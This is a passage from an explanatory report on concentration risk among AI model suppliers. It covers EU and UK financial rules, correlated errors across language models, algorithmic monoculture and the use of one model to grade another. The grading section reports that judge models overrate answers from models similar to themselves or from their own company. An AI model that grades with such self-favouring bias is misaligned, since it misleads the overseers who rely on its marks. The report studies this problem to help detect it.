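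| OpenAI's model through its API | Probably works | Doubtful | Works |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's own computers | Works | Works | Works |

The last option survives all three, but the buyer has to pay for machines that may sit idle most of the year, and the model may be worse at the hardest tasks. A buyer could limit the cost by keeping a small model for the work that must not stop and letting everything else wait. Any of these backups also needs prompts and tests prepared in advance, since most companies take weeks to replace a model in production.

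### What financial supervisors require

Banks depended heavily on a few technology companies before language models arrived, and their supervisors have done more than most regulators to address this dependence. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud companies accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that financial firms named for their AI, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named.

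The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Before signing a contract that supports an important function, a firm has to consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies too much on that company or on others closely connected to it. It also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. The law allows firms to use several suppliers but doesn't require them to.

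DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the technology companies directly. They designate a company as critical based on how many financial firms use it, how much damage its failure would do and how hard it would be to replace. An overseer can then inspect the company, make recommendations and fine it for refusing to cooperate. If the company ignores a recommendation, national authorities can make financial firms stop using it as a last resort.

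The first list of critical companies appeared on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. Its 19 names included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare. So when a European bank buys Claude through Amazon, an overseer examines Amazon, but the bank itself has to judge the risk that Anthropic will withdraw the model.

Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury can designate companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated companies must test how they would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and understand their own supply chains. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate the critical AI and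 cloud companies by the end of the year.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally and can recommend policies but not impose them. Its report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks from AI, as well as the danger that firms using similar models will make similar decisions. A follow-up in October 2025 covered the supply chain for generative AI, including chips, cloud services and models, and found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring it and lacked data.

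These rules deal better with a supplier's technical failures than with an order like the one in June. European supervisors can inspect an American cloud company, but they can't overrule the US Commerce Department. For a European bank using Fable 5, the useful part of DORA would have been the requirement to plan its exit in advance.

Exit plans can also fail together. If a hundred banks use one model maker and all name the same rival as their backup, each plan may look sound, but the rival may not have the capacity to serve them all. DORA's register has a field for the alternative supplier a firm has identified for an important service. Supervisors could add up these entries for each backup and compare the total with its spare capacity, though they would have to get the capacity figures from the suppliers.

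## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A backup supplier can be available and still give the same wrong answer as the supplier it replaces. Status pages would not show the problem, because both services are running. Shared mistakes matter most to buyers who use one model to check another, and to people who deal with several companies that rely on similar models.

### The chance that two models are both wrong

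Suppose one model gets a fraction e1 of tasks wrong and another gets e2 wrong. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two models always fail on the same tasks. Then

chance that both are wrong = e1 × e2 + r × √(e1 × (1 − e1) × e2 × (1 − e2))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the overlap beyond chance, which by the definition of correlation equals the correlation times the product of the two standard deviations. An event with probability e has a standard deviation of √(e × (1 − e)).

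For two models that each fail 10% of the time:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | First model's mistakes that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The share of tasks that two models both get wrong can't exceed the better model's error rate, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. On the Databricks coding benchmark, GPT-6 Luna failed about 11% of tasks and Muse Wonder 5%. Both would fail about 0.55% of tasks if their errors were unrelated, and about 4% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. With that correlation, passing Luna's failures on to Muse Wonder would solve only about one more task in a hundred than using Muse Wonder alone.

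### How often models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions. If models picked among the wrong answers at random, the rates would be 33% on HELM and 13% on the Hugging Face questions.

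These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, while r measures how strongly they tend to fail on the same questions. A buyer who trusts answers on which two models agree needs to know both. Suppose each model fails 10% of four-option questions, r is 0.5, and the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint failures. They agree on the right answer 85.5% of the time and on a wrong one 3.3% of the time, so about 3.7% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their errors were unrelated and they chose wrong answers at random, 0.4% would be wrong.

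Random choice is a low baseline for agreement because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A mistake in the answer key would also make two accurate models look as if they shared an error. These problems probably explain part of the agreement, but they can't easily explain why it depends on who made the models. On the Hugging Face questions, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same underlying architecture 7.6 points more often.

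More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when different companies made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

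The pair in the example above agrees on 88.8% of questions, while two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree on 81.3%. Their similarity is therefore 0.075 ÷ 0.187, or 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

Both studies used older models, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But later work has found shared errors too. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly.

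Suppose a model fails on 10% of tasks. If a partner from the same family also fails on 10%, and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, both would fail on 4.2% of tasks. If a partner from another family fails on 15%, with r at 0.26, both would fail on 4.3%. The second partner's higher failure rate cancels the benefit of its lower correlation. Shared failure rates for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the models come from different companies.

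The figure for forecasting is higher but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Some of the answers may also have leaked into the models' training data.

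### How many independent opinions a group is worth

For a group of n equally accurate models, each pair with correlation r,

effective number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In a simulated prediction market, ten of them got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent. Using different models helps, but they are still not independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 by the same calculation.

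*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models. If 15 models each got 80% of questions right and erred independently, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. The actual vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weaker models also outvoted the best one, so shared errors aren't the only reason the vote did badly.

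Different models also tend to make the same mistakes when they write programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. The solutions failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a majority vote of five gave less than half of the expected gain in reliability.

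### Why the errors match

All the large models are trained on much of the same public internet, so their training data contains the same myths and outdated facts. Developers then train them on people's ratings of their answers, which may make the models behave more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity grew more among models trained to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this.

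Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested the effect of shared data directly. They trained small models to predict facts such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one version the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other from different people in the same dataset. The researchers then calculated

homogenization = rate at which every model fails the same person ÷ rate expected if failures were unrelated

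If two models each fail 10% of people and their failures have a correlation (r) of 0.5, both models fail 5.5% of people. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1%, so the ratio is 5.5. Models trained on the same records usually, but not always, had a higher ratio. Their error rates were almost identical, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

Models can also share weights, because many companies start from the same open-weight model and train it further. On HELM, two of Meta's Llama 3 models, one of which appears to extend the other's model family to images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Bommasani and colleagues found that shared weights don't always have this effect. Their image classifiers built on one shared model failed the same people less often than those trained from scratch, perhaps because these had all learned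 the quirks of one small dataset.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can pass on the stronger model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to limit this effect. But companies can distill each other's models, so distillation may still explain some of the similarity.

Accurate models need not make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But developers would have to aim for such differences, and customers mostly pay for accuracy.

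### One model behind many hosts

A buyer with accounts at five hosts may be using the same model at all of them. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 31%, in the week to 22 November 2026. Those tokens add 961 points to an HHI calculated by model, but would have added only 48 to one calculated by host if twenty hosts had shared the work equally.

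Li and colleagues found that in late 2025, 24 of the 29 hosts on AI Ping, a Chinese routing service, offered at least one DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek-V3/R1 group, available from 23 hosts, received 32% of requests to the popular open-weight models in the study.

Buying from several of these hosts protects against an outage at one of them but does little to prevent harm from the model's mistakes. A column in Communications of the ACM makes the same distinction for safety equipment, where a second pump helps only if one pump is enough, the failure of one doesn't make the other more likely to fail, and the two are fundamentally different. Two hosts of the same DeepSeek model can meet the first two conditions but not the third.

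Two copies of a model don't make exactly the same mistakes, because models choose their words partly at random and hosts use different settings. At the correlation of 0.68 measured for agents on the same model, two copies that each fail 10% of the time would both be wrong 7.1% of the time. That is lower than the 10% for one copy, but much higher than the 1% expected from a backup whose errors were independent.

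### When every firm uses the same model

Shared errors can also harm people other than the buyer. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can make every firm worse off, even if the algorithm is better than each firm's own judgment and never breaks down.

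In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can make its own ranked list or use a more accurate one available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 60 and 20 to either firm. A firm's own list puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model. In this standard model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

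| | Rival uses its own list | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own list | 69.66 | 69.08 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 71.26 | 69.55 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 69.55 each, although both would have got 69.66 from their own lists. When the firms share a list, the one that hires second has to take the next name on a list that may have been wrong from the start, whereas with separate lists it makes its own judgment of the remaining candidates.

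The loss here is less than 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm has no effect. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms, they gain from sharing it. The result shows that sharing can do harm in normal conditions, but not that the harm is usually large. It also applies only to firms that compete for the same thing, such as a worker or a deal.

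Bommasani and colleagues worry that if every employer screens résumés with the same system, someone it misjudges may never get an interview anywhere. In their experiments, individuals were more likely than racial groups to suffer repeated failures, so a check for discrimination between groups could miss people whom every system misjudges.

Kim and colleagues used 20 language models to simulate hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model with one ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Using a mix of models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, and some of the remaining 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

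Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that interviews matter mainly because they lead to jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, employers go down their lists until they fill the jobs, so ten people are left out whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Kim and colleagues' own simulation of the full job market supports part of this, since applicants who found work got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model.

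This reply works where the number of places is fixed and each person can take only one. It doesn't cover decisions without a quota. A fraud filter won't approve someone because other companies rejected them, so a mistake in a widely used filter could lead every company using it to reject the same customer.

### Whether a shared model is easier to repair

Software experts had a similar argument about Microsoft's dominance in the 2000s. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) points out that nothing can save a blighted potato crop, but Microsoft's engineers could write a patch for every copy of their database software after the SQL Slammer worm began to spread.

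A widely used model also has more people who might notice its faults. If each customer has a 1% chance of noticing a particular mistake in a month, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 10% with ten customers and almost 100% with a thousand. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to trace when one algorithm makes all the decisions than when many interact.

These advantages depend on customers recognizing the mistake, telling the maker, and getting the corrected version. Nobody will report a wrong answer that everyone believes, however many customers there are. The maker of a closed model can correct every copy at once, although a bad update would also reach everyone at once. Nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model at once, because each host and each company running its own copy has to install the new version. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3/R1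 was still heavily used after V3.1 and V3.2 came out. A correction also does little for someone who has already lost a job or a loan because of the mistake.

Differences between customers can limit the damage from a shared flaw. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, notes that the Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because people's networks and defenses differed. Companies that use the same language model likewise have different prompts, tests and human reviewers. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defend a monoculture in which software automatically varies each copy. This variation protects well against an attacker who needs every copy to be identical, but less well against a false claim learned in training, which a model can repeat in many different wordings.

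### Checking one model with another

Companies often have one model grade another's work, because human grading is slow and expensive. A judge that shares the other model's misconceptions will mark answers based on them as correct. When Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, each one overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it couldn't recognize right answers to questions it got wrong.

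Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, an Alibaba Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen 41%. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A company that chooses models by these marks may end up with the ones whose mistakes its judge is least able to detect.

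A second model's answer can be worth buying even when the two models' errors are correlated. Suppose each model fails 10% of yes-or-no tasks, a failure costs $20, and a person settles every disagreement for $2. If the errors are unrelated, the models disagree on 18% of tasks, so review costs $0.36 per task and prevents $1.80 of losses. If the errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5, the models disagree on 9% of tasks, so review costs $0.18 and prevents $0.90. The net gain halves, from $1.44 to $0.72 per task, but is still much larger than the price of a cheap model's answer.

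Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that finds some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair both accepted were false, and the test could prove a minimum of 2% to 11%. It misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

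Checks that don't use a language model are less likely to repeat a model's mistakes. A company can run the code, recalculate the total or look up the cited law. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which AI agents use 21 methods of building a portfolio, and warns that a shared model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It recommends running the agents on several models and combining them with ordinary calculation programs.

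Buyers who rely on a second model can measure how much the models' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the models' observed behavior and checking the result against real failures. For two models that each fail 10% of the time, a test of 200 tasks with known answers would produce about two joint failures if the errors were unrelated and about 11 if r were 0.5. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two cases apart.
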